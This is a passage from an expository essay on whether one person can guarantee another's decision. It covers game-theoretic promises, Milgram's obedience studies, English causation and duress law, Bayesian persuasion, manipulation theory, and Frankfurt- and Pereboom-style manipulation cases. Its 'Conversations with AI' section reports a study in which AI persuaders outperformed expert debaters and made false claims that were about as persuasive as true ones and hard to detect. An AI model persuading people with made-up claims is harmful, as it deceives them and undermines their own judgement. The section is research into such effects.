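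The promise in the stag hunt works whatever Ben chooses, much as a letter can work in every column of the brother's table, so Ann no longer needs to predict what Ben will do. But to guarantee that she hunts stag, the promise would also have to work whatever her desires, beliefs and dispositions were, and it can fail in several ways.

The outsider may be wrong about what the players want. Suppose Ben enjoys hunting hare so much that it is worth 5 to him. He will hunt hare despite the promise, while Ann, who trusts it, hunts stag alone. The outsider then owes her 4 and has not brought about the joint hunt. To get Ben to hunt stag, the outsider would have to know his preference beforehand and pay him more than 1 even when they catch the stag. Monderer and Tennenholtz found that when players have private information about their own preferences, it is in general impossible to bring about an outcome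 without paying.

The players may also doubt the promise. If Ann thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the outsider will pay, hunting stag alone is worth 2 to her. Hunting stag is then worth 4q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 2q, which is at least 3 only if q is at least 0.5. She needs less confidence in Ben than she did without the promise, but she can ignore him only if she is at least 75 per cent sure that the outsider will pay. Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that everyone believes the promises and that the outsider can see what the players do.

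Finally, a player may not choose by the payoffs in the table. An outsider might threaten to take 4 from anyone who hunts hare. Hunting hare would then be worth −1, less than even a failed stag hunt. But if Ann refuses all threats as a policy, like the people who made themselves immune to them, she will hunt hare and pay the fine. One could redraw the table to show that giving in lowers her payoff, in which case the outsider was wrong about her preferences. Either way, the threat fails, and the outsider would have had less reason to make it if they had known her policy.

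### Obedience and the sense of agency

The psychologist Stanley Milgram measured how many people would obey an order to hurt someone. In experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, he told participants that they were helping with a study of memory. An experimenter instructed them to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake, and to raise the voltage each time, from 15 volts to 450. The man was an actor and received no shocks. If participants hesitated, the experimenter used a series of fixed phrases to urge them on, the last of which was "You have no other choice, you must go on." Milgram ran many variations of the experiment, usually with 40 new participants in each.

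| Arrangement | Participants out of 40 who continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| The man was in another room and pounded on the wall | 26 |
| The participant had to press the man's hand onto a plate | 12 |
| The experimenter gave orders by telephone | 9 |
| Two other "participants", who were actors, refused first | 4 |
| Someone else gave the shocks and the participant helped | 37 |
| The participant chose the voltage | 1 |

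The experimenter did not coerce anybody in Nozick's sense, because he made no threats. He had told the participants that they could keep their payment whatever happened. The results show that an outsider can greatly change how many people do something by changing who gives the order, where it is given from and who else is present. But some people refused in every arrangement, so the experimenter could not have guaranteed that any particular participant would obey.

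In 1968 Martin Orne and Charles Holland argued that many participants must have suspected that the shocks were not real, or trusted that a university would not let anyone come to harm. Gina Perry and colleagues later analysed Milgram's assistant's records of how far participants believed the shocks were real. In 18 of 23 variations, those who fully believed this stopped at a lower average voltage than the others. Perry also found from recordings that the experimenter often went beyond his script to keep people going. If these critics are right, the figures are too high an estimate of how many people will knowingly hurt a stranger on request.

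Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher have questioned whether the participants were obeying orders at all. They think many continued because they believed in the study's scientific purpose. In a partial replication that Jerry Burger published in 2009, nobody continued after hearing the final phrase, about having no other choice. On this interpretation, participants who continued had decided that the experiment was worth helping with, which makes them more like people acting on a mistaken reason than like people whose will has given way.

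Emilie Caspar and colleagues (2016) studied how it feels to follow an order, which Milgram's results do not show. Pairs of volunteers took turns as agent and victim. The agent pressed one of two keys. One key took a small sum of money from the victim or, in another group, gave the victim a painful but harmless shock. The other key did neither. Sometimes the agent chose freely, and sometimes the experimenter said which key to press. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds after the key press, and the agent estimated the delay. People tend to judge an action and its result as closer together in time when they act voluntarily. Psychologists call this effect temporal binding and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions are one's own. Agents gave longer estimates when they were following orders, which suggests that they had a weaker sense of agency.

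Later experiments had similar results. In *Obedience induces agentic shifts by increasing the perceived time between own action* (2024), participants judged the delay to be longer under orders even though they never took the victim's place, so they could not have been excusing themselves by thinking that their own turn would come. *Only giving orders?* (2018) found the effect whether or not the key press led to a shock. Its first experiment also found that the people who gave the orders had a weaker sense of agency than people who chose freely and pressed the key themselves, so perhaps nobody in a chain of command feels fully responsible.

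These studies measure the feeling of agency only indirectly, through temporal binding, which some psychologists think partly reflects how people perceive causes and effects in general. The agents may also have felt less agency because somebody else had already picked the key, which left them less to decide, though they could have refused to press it. *The obedient mind and the volitional brain* (2021) notes that a reduced sense of agency is highly relevant in cases of legal responsibility, but a court also has to consider what the person did and could have done.

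### How the law treats the person who chooses

In *Causation in the Law*, H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré wrote that a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed intervention" normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility for what follows, if the second person means to exploit the situation and is not working with the first. English courts treat such an act as the start of a new chain of causes, even though it would not have happened without the first person's act.

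The House of Lords applied this idea in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* in 2007. According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note on the case, a man told Kennedy that he wanted something to make him sleep. Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and handed it to him. The man injected himself, gave back the empty syringe and soon appeared to stop breathing. He was dead by the time he reached hospital. A jury convicted Kennedy of manslaughter. The Lords had to decide when it is right to convict someone who supplies a drug that another person freely takes and dies from. They answered, as quoted in a later judgment on The National Archives website: "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult never." They overturned the conviction because, as LawTeacher's *R v Kennedy* explains, they thought the criminal law should respect free will and treat an adult of sound mind as autonomous.

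The Lords held that Kennedy had not caused the man to take the heroin, though they did not dispute that the man would have lived if Kennedy had given him none. Similarly, if Mara accepted the job after her brother wrote her an honest letter, they would presumably have said that he had not caused her to accept. Anyone who helps or encourages another person to commit a crime can still be guilty of it, under separate rules that judges developed because they did not regard the helper as causing the act. Those rules could not apply to Kennedy, because injecting oneself with heroin is not a crime.

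Lord Bingham and his colleagues allowed for exceptions, including people who are very young or who act under duress or because they were deceived. But duress is a narrow defence to a criminal charge. In *R v Hasan* (2005), a man claimed that a violent associate had forced him to commit a burglary. Lord Bingham held that the threat must be of death or serious injury to the defendant or someone close to them. A threat to Mara's windows would therefore not excuse her if she robbed a shop. Courts also judge the defendant's response by an objective standard, so the defence would not help the man with a terror of bees, although he is Frankfurt's clearest example of someone with no choice.

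The courts also consider what else the defendant could have done. According to Crown Prosecution Service guidance, people lose the defence if they failed to take a reasonable opportunity to make the threat ineffective, such as by going to the police. LCCSA's *R v HASAN (2005)*, a summary by a solicitors' association, adds that the defence is not available to people who chose to associate with criminals and should have foreseen that someone might threaten them. These rules would make little sense if a threat worked like the wind in Aristotle's example, because a person carried off by the wind is not deciding what to do. Lord Bingham described duress as an excuse for otherwise criminal conduct, not a justification of it.

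Duress is no defence to murder or attempted murder, as a revision guide from PastPaperHero notes. Someone who kills an innocent stranger to avoid being killed by a gangster is guilty of murder, however credible the threat was. Aristotle had a similar thought about Alcmaeon, who claims in a play by Euripides that he was forced to kill his mother. Aristotle found the claim absurd, and wrote that there are perhaps some acts that nobody can force us to do, because we ought to die first.

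## Persuasion by information and argument

Mara's brother could also get her to take the job by convincing her that it is a good one, without paying or threatening her. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) divide ways of getting people to act into incentives, which change what they gain by acting, and persuasion, which changes what they believe. In a later review, Kamenica (2019) adds that an outsider can also make an action easier, as Mara's brother would by driving her to work.

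Persuasion depends on what people make of what they are told. Mara's brother can show her the firm's accounts, but they won't persuade her if she thinks he forged them, or if she doesn't care how long the firm will last. He can also persuade her without new facts, by pointing out that she added up her pay wrongly or reminding her of a pension she overlooked. In each case, she judges whether he is right and how much it matters. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model covers only persuasion by evidence, because its listener is ideally rational and so makes no mistakes that anyone could point out.

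### The prosecutor and the judge

Kamenica and Gentzkow ask how much a persuader can achieve with a rational listener who knows what the persuader wants. In their main example, a judge has to convict or acquit a defendant. She thinks convicting an innocent person is as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, which is called their prior.

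1. The prosecutor commits himself to an investigation, for instance by choosing which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to question. This settles how likely each result is if the defendant is guilty, and how likely it is if the defendant is innocent.
2. The law makes him report the result in full. The judge knows which investigation he chose.
3. She uses Bayes's rule to work out how probable guilt is, given that result.
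4. She convicts if this probability is at least 0.5.

If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge always acquits. If he uncovers the whole truth, she convicts the 30 per cent of defendants who are guilty. He does best with an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and also three in seven of the innocent ones. The probability that it implicates a defendant is then

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6,

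and the probability that an implicated defendant is guilty is

0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

This is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that 70 per cent are innocent and that the prosecutor chose the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

Half of the people the judge convicts are innocent, but she makes no more mistakes than she would have without the investigation. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she is right about all 30 guilty defendants and 40 of the innocent ones, which is also 70. The prosecutor has designed the investigation so that only he benefits from it. If it left her more than barely convinced of a defendant's guilt, he could let it implicate a few more innocent people and she would still convict.

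### Why the prosecutor cannot do better

After the investigation, the judge's belief in guilt is 0 in 40 per cent of cases and 0.5 in the other 60 per cent. The average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the same as her prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that the average equals the prior for every investigation. If finding a fingerprint would make her more confident of guilt, failing to find one must make her less confident, and the two changes cancel out when weighted by their probabilities. They also prove that the prosecutor can produce any pattern of beliefs that averages 0.3 by choosing a suitable investigation.

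The limit on persuasion follows from this. Let p be the prior, t the threshold at which the judge convicts, and q the probability that she convicts. Whenever she convicts, her belief is at least t, and whenever she acquits, it is at least 0. Her average belief is therefore at least q × t. Since her average belief equals p,

q × t ≤ p, and so q ≤ p / t.

With a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is 0.6, so the investigation described above is the best possible. The limit reaches 1 only when p is at least t, and then the judge would convict without hearing any evidence. A persuader who can only give evidence to a rational listener can therefore guarantee an action only if the listener would have taken it anyway.

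The prosecutor can't avoid the limit by investigating further, because a series of investigations is equivalent to a single long one. However, the limit applies only before anyone knows the facts. If the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor's best investigation is certain to end in a conviction, but he can't influence whether the defendant is guilty.

Mara's brother is in a similar position. After the letter about the firm's troubles, she thought the chance of the job going well was 0.4, and she will accept only if it is at least 0.5. Suppose he arranges for her to spend a trial day at the firm. The day is certain to go well if the job would, and has a 2/3 chance of going well if the job would not. The chance of a good day is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.8, and after a good day she will put the chance of the job going well at 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 and accept. No other evidence could give him a better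 chance of persuading her, because the limit, p / t, is also 0.8. To do better, he would have to change what the job is worth to her. A present worth 3 to her if she accepts would lower her threshold to 0.45 and raise the limit to about 0.89.

### What the result depends on

The prosecutor reaches 60 per cent only because the judge can rely on his report. If he could hide or invent results, she would have less reason to believe him. Kamenica and Gentzkow think that persuaders can often commit themselves to reporting honestly. For example, the United States Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, and the main medical journals consider only trials that researchers registered before enrolling patients. Persuaders who can't commit themselves do no better and may do worse, so the limit still holds.

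The model also assumes that the two sides start with the same prior. Suppose the judge's prior is 0.3, but the prosecutor, who has met the defendant, puts the probability of guilt at 0.6. He expects the same investigation to produce a conviction with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 3/7, or about 0.77. The judge still puts the probability of conviction at 0.6, and which of them is right depends on how often such defendants are guilty. Alonso and Câmara, in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study persuaders and listeners whose priors differ.

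When the judge's belief is exactly 0.5, she is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, and the model assumes that she does what the prosecutor wants. This assumption matters little, because if she acquits when indifferent, he can aim for a belief of 0.51 and get a conviction in 0.3 / 0.51, or about 59 per cent, of cases.

A mistake about her threshold can harm him much more. Suppose she actually convicts only at 0.6. If he knew this, he could still get convictions in half of all cases. But if he designs his investigation for a threshold of 0.5, her belief that a defendant is guilty never rises above 0.5, and she acquits everyone. Similarly, Robertson found that when a judge is averse to losses, persuasion becomes impossible if the prosecutor underestimates how averse she is.

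Other sources of information are also a danger to the prosecutor. His best investigation leaves the judge only just willing to convict, so a single unexpected witness for the defence is enough to change the verdict. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the model to a judge who learns things for herself, and the prosecutor must then treat her response to any result as partly random. Similarly, a phone call from Mara's former colleague on Thursday could undo the effect of a good trial day.

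### Listeners who depend on one another

Listeners often care what the others will do, as depositors do in a bank run. A persuader then has to consider what they expect of one another as well as what they believe about the facts. Ann and Ben's stag hunt shows how much this can matter. Suppose they both think there is a 0.3 chance that the stag is lame, in which case even a lone hunter will catch it and get 4 instead of 0. A gamekeeper wants them to hunt stag, but can only show them both evidence about the stag.

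If Ann and Ben trust each other, they will hunt the stag without the gamekeeper showing them anything, because together they will catch it whether or not it is lame. If each expects the other to hunt hare, Ann will hunt stag only if she thinks the probability that it is lame is at least 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 equals the 3 she can get from hunting hare. The gamekeeper's chance of convincing her of that is at most 0.3 / 0.75, or 40 per cent, so he will probably fail.

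Inostroza and Pavan (2025), in *Adversarial coordination and public information design*, study a designer of public information whose audience is deciding whether to invest in something whose profits depend partly on how many others invest. The designer does not trust her audience, so she judges every policy by its worst possible outcome. They show that her best policy always leads everyone to take the same action, so that nobody is uncertain about what the others will do.

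A less pessimistic approach is to assume that people choose the less risky option, which in a game like the stag hunt is the one that would be better if the other player were equally likely to do either thing. *Information Design in Coordination Games with Risk Dominant Equilibrium Selection* (Ebert, Kadane and colleagues, 2020) looks for the public information most likely to get such players to the outcome that is best for all of them. Under this assumption, Ann would need to think the stag is at least 50 per cent likely to be lame, and the gamekeeper could succeed up to 60 per cent of the time.

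He may do better still by releasing evidence bit by bit, if he can. *Informational Puts* (2024) shows that a policymaker who can keep providing information while people are making their choices can make the outcome she prefers the only equilibrium. In one of its models, this works even though people also learn from events she does not control. But the people in all of these models draw correct conclusions from whatever they learn.

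### Listeners who make mistakes

The limit of p / t comes from Bayes's rule, so it does not protect people who reason badly. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of the evidence on how messages affect behaviour, describes models in which people have limited memories, ignore the persuader's motives, or count the same information twice.

Counting the same information more than once can badly distort a decision. Suppose a witness accuses every guilty defendant and nine out of ten innocent ones. An accusation is then very weak evidence, and should raise the judge's belief in guilt only from 0.3 to about 0.32. But if the prosecutor has the witness repeat it, and the judge treats each repetition as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds of guilt by 10/9 every time she hears it. The odds start at 3 to 7 and are better than even after the ninth time, so she convicts. She will convict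 whenever the witness makes an accusation, which happens in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 93 per cent, of cases, while a perfectly rational judge would never convict on this evidence.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow report signs of such mistakes outside the laboratory. Financial analysts are more likely to recommend a company's shares if their employer also does banking business with it. The bias is so strong that investors should more or less ignore these recommendations. Large institutions did, but individual investors did not. Some messages also work without giving any relevant information. When a South African lender posted loan offers to its previous clients, 9.1 per cent applied if the letter included a photograph of a woman, compared with 8.5 per cent without one. Many people would call the photograph manipulation, and it had the same effect as cutting the monthly interest rate from 6.5 to 4.5 per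 cent.

People partly allow for a persuader's motives. In the 2000 American presidential election, *The New York Times* and *The Denver Post* both endorsed Al Gore. The Denver endorsement surprised readers and moved about three times as many of those who could still be persuaded. One would expect this if readers learn little from a paper that always endorses the same party.

### How many people change what they do

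DellaVigna and Gentzkow compare studies by their persuasion rates. The persuasion rate is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, out of those who receive a message and would not have acted as it asks without it. The formula is

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0),

where y_T and y_C are the shares who act in the treatment group and the control group, e_T and e_C are the shares who receive the message, and y_0 is the share who would act without any message. In a field experiment in New Haven, for example, researchers sent canvassers to encourage people to vote. Turnout was 47.2 per cent among the people they tried to visit and 44.8 per cent among the others, a difference of only 2.4 points. But the canvassers reached only 27.9 per cent of the people on their list, and many of those would have voted anyway. The persuasion rate was therefore 15.6 per cent.

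| Message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Cards in the post encouraging people to vote | 1.0% |
| A canvasser's visit encouraging people to vote | 15.6% |
| Fox News on cable television (voting Republican) | 11.6% |
| A visit asking for money for a little-known charity from another state | 11.0% |
| A visit asking for money for a local university | 29.7% |

The figure for postal cards is a minimum because it is calculated as if everyone read them. DellaVigna and Gentzkow also warn that these rates are averages and depend on the message, the persuader's incentives and what the audience already believes.

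Changing which candidate people vote for is much harder than getting them to the polls. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments on American campaigns with nine of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed about one vote for every 800 voters on average, an effect of 0.13 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman thought the evidence could support at most one in 175. In their own experiments, canvassers spoke to voters face to face, and the average effect was also about zero.

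Campaigns did seem to persuade people several months before an election, when the researchers measured the effect immediately, but the effect had faded by election day. They also moved votes by about 3 points on average in referendums and similar ballot measures, where voters have no party label to guide them. Kalla and Broockman think that by the end of a general election campaign, voters have already heard the arguments they care about and can rely on the candidates' parties for the rest. This is similar to what the model predicts for a listener whose prior is far from the threshold.

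### Conversations with AI

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found much larger effects from conversations of about 15 minutes. In three of their four experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

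Ordinary members of the public moved people's ratings by 4.7 points on average. Experienced competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by about 13. The debaters had chosen the proposals, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Many of them then spent about eight hours practising against the AI and studying what it would have said in their place. After this practice, they moved ratings by 9.7 points, still 4.1 fewer than the AI in that experiment.

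The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive, and false claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People could barely tell which persuaders had made things up.

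These results are hard to explain with the model of the judge. A persuader cannot move the judge's average belief in a direction chosen beforehand if she knows what kind of evidence to expect. But the AI moved people's average rating by 13 points towards whatever proposal it was defending. Ratings of a policy are not probabilities, and people may have learned that the case for the proposal was better than they had thought. But if they could not tell false claims from true ones, and did not allow for this, some of the change in their ratings was probably a mistake. It would help to know whether the same AI could move similar people just as far in the opposite direction.

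In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on the people who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The effect on donations had also disappeared. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to talk to a stranger, so the effects may be smaller among people who can just close the window.

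### From an average to one person

An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved by 13 points. It could also mean that 13 people in 100 went from complete opposition to complete support while the rest stayed where they were, or that many people moved towards the proposal and fewer moved away. Researchers can't fully separate these possibilities, because nobody can observe what the same person would have thought after a different conversation. Similarly, a persuasion rate of 15.6 per cent doesn't show which people a canvasser will persuade, or whether those people would respond to a different message.

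Among the people who opposed a proposal before talking to the AI, 48 per cent supported it after one short conversation, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for human persuaders. The AI still failed to persuade slightly more than half of these people, including some it had argued with for as long as they would let it.

Further conversations might win over some of the others. If each attempt had an independent 48 per cent chance of success, only about 4 per cent of opponents would remain after five attempts. But the attempts are unlikely to be independent, because people who have resisted once are probably harder to persuade than average. Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effect.

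Persuaders can also choose whom to approach. In a summary of their research for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the canvassing organisation Working America ran experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voters its canvassers could persuade. By concentrating on those voters in one state, it gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race. That could decide a close election, even though most of the conversations would not change anyone's vote. Mara's brother wants to persuade only Mara, so he can't make up for a failure by talking to somebody else.

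## Manipulation, and whose decision it is

If arguments don't persuade Mara, her brother could nag her every evening, sulk whenever she mentions staying, or make her feel guilty about their parents' money worries. These methods are neither arguments nor threats, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists similar tactics as ordinary examples of manipulation. Philosophers who write about free will use "manipulation" for more drastic cases, in which neuroscientists or brainwashers remake much of somebody's mind. In both kinds of case, people disagree about whether the choice is still the victim's own.

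### Four accounts of manipulation

Subliminal advertising would clearly be manipulation if it worked as people often imagine, with a message too brief to notice making Mara accept without considering anything. But defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason is too narrow, because someone who feels guilty or nagged is still thinking about what to do. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define it more broadly as hidden influence, which people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Their definition seems to cover a surgeon who gets patients to agree to an operation by telling them that 90 per cent survive it, knowing that fewer would agree if they heard that 10 per cent die. It does not cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because the parents know what the teenager is doing.

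Other philosophers think of manipulation as trickery. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that manipulators try to make them fall short. A belief should be true, for example, and an emotion should fit the situation. On this account, Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and groundless jealousy. Someone can also manipulate without lying, for instance by getting Mara to dwell on a trivial drawback of her present job. Defenders of the account disagree about whether the belief has to be faulty in fact or only in the manipulator's opinion. Suppose the brother tells her the firm is sound when he thinks it is about to fail, and it turns out to be sound. He has manipulated her only on the second version. Neither version covers friends who truthfully say they will think less of her if she refuses, though many people would call this manipulation.

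If manipulation is a kind of pressure, stronger than rational persuasion but weaker than coercion, it is easy to explain why peer pressure counts as manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is a good idea, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Iago, however, manipulates Othello by misleading him, without needing to pressure him. Most philosophers who discuss pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through pressure.

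Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure would not explain why we use one word for both. Noggle's more recent answer is that both work by getting people to make mistakes. Tricked people adopt a faulty belief or feeling, and people who give in to pressure act against their own better judgement. This seems right about some people who give in to nagging. But Mara might reasonably conclude that the two jobs are about equally good and that accepting will at least get her some peace. Her brother would still have nagged her into it, though it is hard to see what mistake she made.

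Michael Klenk looks at the manipulator instead. In his view, people manipulate when they choose a method of influence without caring whether it shows the other person good reasons. This fits the brother who goes through his list of letters and posts whichever one will make Mara accept. His letter might happen to contain excellent reasons, but he would have sent a misleading one just as readily. Klenk's account also seems to cover a candidate who wears a smart suit to an interview because it works. The suit reveals almost nothing about how good he would be at the job, and he may never have wondered whether it does. Yet few people would say that he manipulates the interviewers.

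Some philosophers conclude that manipulation has no definition. Felicia Ackerman lists features such as deception, pressure and playing on non-rational impulses, and argues that none is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Shlomo Cohen thinks that cases of manipulation resemble one another to varying degrees, and that the metaphor of operating a person like a machine connects them.

In most of these cases the victim still decides, although the metaphor suggests otherwise. If Mara accepts out of guilt, she has thought about the job, given too much weight to her parents' troubles and settled on an answer. Manipulation can even support a decision someone has already made. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner and is now tempted to go back. A friend uses a manipulative tactic to stop her from going back. The friend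 may have done something wrong, since it would have been better to find another way, but it would be odd to say that the friend decided for her that she should leave.

### A guarantee that never has to act

In 1969 Frankfurt described a case in which one person guarantees what another will do without interfering. Black wants Jones to do something, but would rather not get involved. He waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Black sees that Jones is going to decide against it, he will make Jones decide in favour, perhaps by hypnosis or by altering Jones's brain. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

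Frankfurt used the case to attack the principle that people are responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems as responsible as he would have been without Black. The case also shows that guaranteeing an action is different from making the decision. Suppose Mara's brother hires Black.

| Where Mara's own thinking leads | What Black does | What Mara does | Who settles it |
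|---|---|---|---|
| To accepting | Nothing | Accepts | Mara |
| To refusing | Alters her brain | Accepts | Black, at least in part |

No letter could give the brother this guarantee. Mara accepts in both rows, whether or not her former colleague rings and the train is late. But if her own thinking leads her to accept, he has added nothing to her decision. She would give the pay and the commute as her reasons, and Black would not appear in a full account of how she reached her answer. The brother's guarantee depends on what would have happened if she had been inclined to refuse, but who made the decision depends on what did happen.

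The main objection is that Black has to know when to step in. If he waits until Jones has decided, he is too late to control the decision, so he needs some earlier sign, such as a blush that appears whenever Jones is about to decide in favour. Robert Kane and David Widerker argued that this creates a dilemma. If the sign is infallible, presumably something in Jones already determines what he will decide. Anyone who thinks people are not responsible for decisions determined in advance will then deny that Jones is responsible. But if the sign is fallible, Jones can blush and still decide against, so Black cannot guarantee the decision he wants.

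Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that we have free will, suggested a way round the dilemma. Black could watch for a step that a person must take before deciding otherwise, but that doesn't settle the decision. Suppose Mara could refuse only if she first thought hard about the colleagues she would leave. Black would alter her brain as soon as she had that thought. If she never has it, and nothing determined beforehand that she wouldn't, she accepts without her answer having been determined in advance. Critics can reply that she could still have had the thought. But it would be surprising if her responsibility for accepting depended on that, since having the thought would only have prompted Black to make her accept.

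This dilemma matters more for responsibility than for the difference between guaranteeing and deciding. Suppose Black's sign is infallible because Mara's character and circumstances already determine that she will accept. This may undermine her freedom, but it doesn't make the decision Black's, since he has only predicted it. If the sign is fallible, he hasn't guaranteed that she will accept.

### Professor Plum and Ernie

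Pereboom is better known for an argument about people who do interfere. Buckareff (2025) sets out the argument's four cases in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In each, Professor Plum decides for selfish reasons to murder Ms White, and does so.

1. Neuroscientists who can control Plum's brain from a distance press a button just before he starts to deliberate. This makes him reason more selfishly and ensures that he decides to kill White, which he would not have done otherwise.
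2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, and this later leads him to the same decision.
3. Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason this way.
4. Plum is an ordinary human being in a deterministic world, where the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including his decision.

Compatibilists, who think that people can be free and responsible in a deterministic world, have proposed various conditions for responsibility. Pereboom designs his cases so that Plum meets these conditions in every one. Plum acts in character, wants to be moved by the desires that move him, and can understand moral reasons and control himself in light of them.

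1. Plum is not responsible for the murder when the neuroscientists press the button.
2. No difference between any case and the next could explain why he would be responsible in one and not in the other.
3. So the ordinary Plum is not responsible either.

Pereboom thinks the best explanation is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision in every case. He adds that it would make no difference if a machine that nobody had designed, rather than the neuroscientists, had manipulated Plum.

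Alfred Mele's zygote argument needs only one case. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She works out which zygote would grow into someone who would bring it about, assembles that zygote atom by atom and places it in a woman called Mary. The child, Ernie, grows up like anyone else and learns to control himself unusually well. Thirty years later, he deliberates carefully, does what he judges best and brings about the event. The argument is:

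1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not free or responsible when he does this.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility are concerned, there is no important difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any other zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
3. So nobody in a deterministic universe is free or responsible.

Mele does not endorse the argument. He warns that some people may judge Ernie unfree partly because they already think determinism rules out freedom, in which case their judgement is poor evidence that it does.

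Pereboom and Mele do not deny that Plum and Ernie make decisions. They ask whether it can be unfair to blame someone for a decision that comes from their own deliberation. Diana achieved everything the brother wanted and more, because she fixed Ernie's decision decades ahead without telling him anything, yet he still had to consider the matter and reach that decision.

### Three compatibilist replies

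Some compatibilists accept that manipulated people can be responsible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* quotes Frankfurt, who wrote in 2002 that a manipulator might give someone a whole new character, and that the person would be responsible for the choices it led to. He argued that circumstances we don't control shape all of us anyway, and that it doesn't matter whether they are natural forces or other people's plans. Michael McKenna similarly argues that if no difference between Pereboom's cases matters, one can also start from the ordinary Plum, whom most people would blame, and conclude that he is responsible in the other cases too. John Martin Fischer agrees that the manipulated Plum is morally responsible, but thinks he is not blameworthy.

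This reply is hard to accept when the change is sudden. Mele describes Beth, who is nothing like her colleague Ann until brainwashers secretly make her a near copy of Ann overnight. The next day both women act on the same values. Ann seems free, but many people would say Beth is not. If they are right, freedom depends partly on the past, much as a burn is a sunburn only if the sun caused it. Fischer and Mark Ravizza therefore require that people come to own the way they make decisions. People do so as they grow up, by learning that what they do makes a difference and that others may fairly hold them to account for it. Ishtiyaque Haji requires that people's values be authentic, so a child's sweetness does not count if her parents beat her into it.

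Requiring a suitable history deals well with Beth's case, but a manipulator can supply the history too. The neuroscientists who program Plum from the start could also make him go through the process that Fischer and Ravizza describe. Ernie's case is even harder, since his upbringing was normal and the only unusual thing about him happened before he had a mind. A compatibilist must either explain why the origin of his zygote would excuse him or accept that he can be fully responsible for a crime that Diana planned in detail.

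Buckareff has a more radical reply to the case with the button. He thinks that Plum is not responsible because he has not even made a decision. The argument starts from an example by Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads your intentions from your brain and chooses to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. Your arm goes up as you intended, but once you had formed the intention, it was entirely up to him whether your arm moved. Like the climber whose grip loosens, you have an intention that leads to a matching movement, but by the wrong route. John Bishop called such routes heteromesial, because they run through another agent's intentional actions. In outline, Buckareff argues that:

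1. If the process that starts from a person's intention passes under the control of someone else who ensures the outcome, the person does not act intentionally.
2. In the case with the button, Plum intends to make up his mind about killing White, and the neuroscientists control how he makes it up.
3. So Plum does not intentionally decide to kill White.
4. Nobody controls the ordinary Plum in this way, so there is an important difference between the cases.

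Buckareff allows that a device in someone's head can leave their agency intact. A patient with brain damage might need an implant to make any decisions at all. The implant would have no aims of its own and would work as a part of the patient. Similarly, if the neuroscientists had promised to help Plum achieve his goals, whatever they were, they and Plum would share responsibility for the murder. Instead, they take the decision away from him by guiding his deliberation towards an outcome they have chosen.

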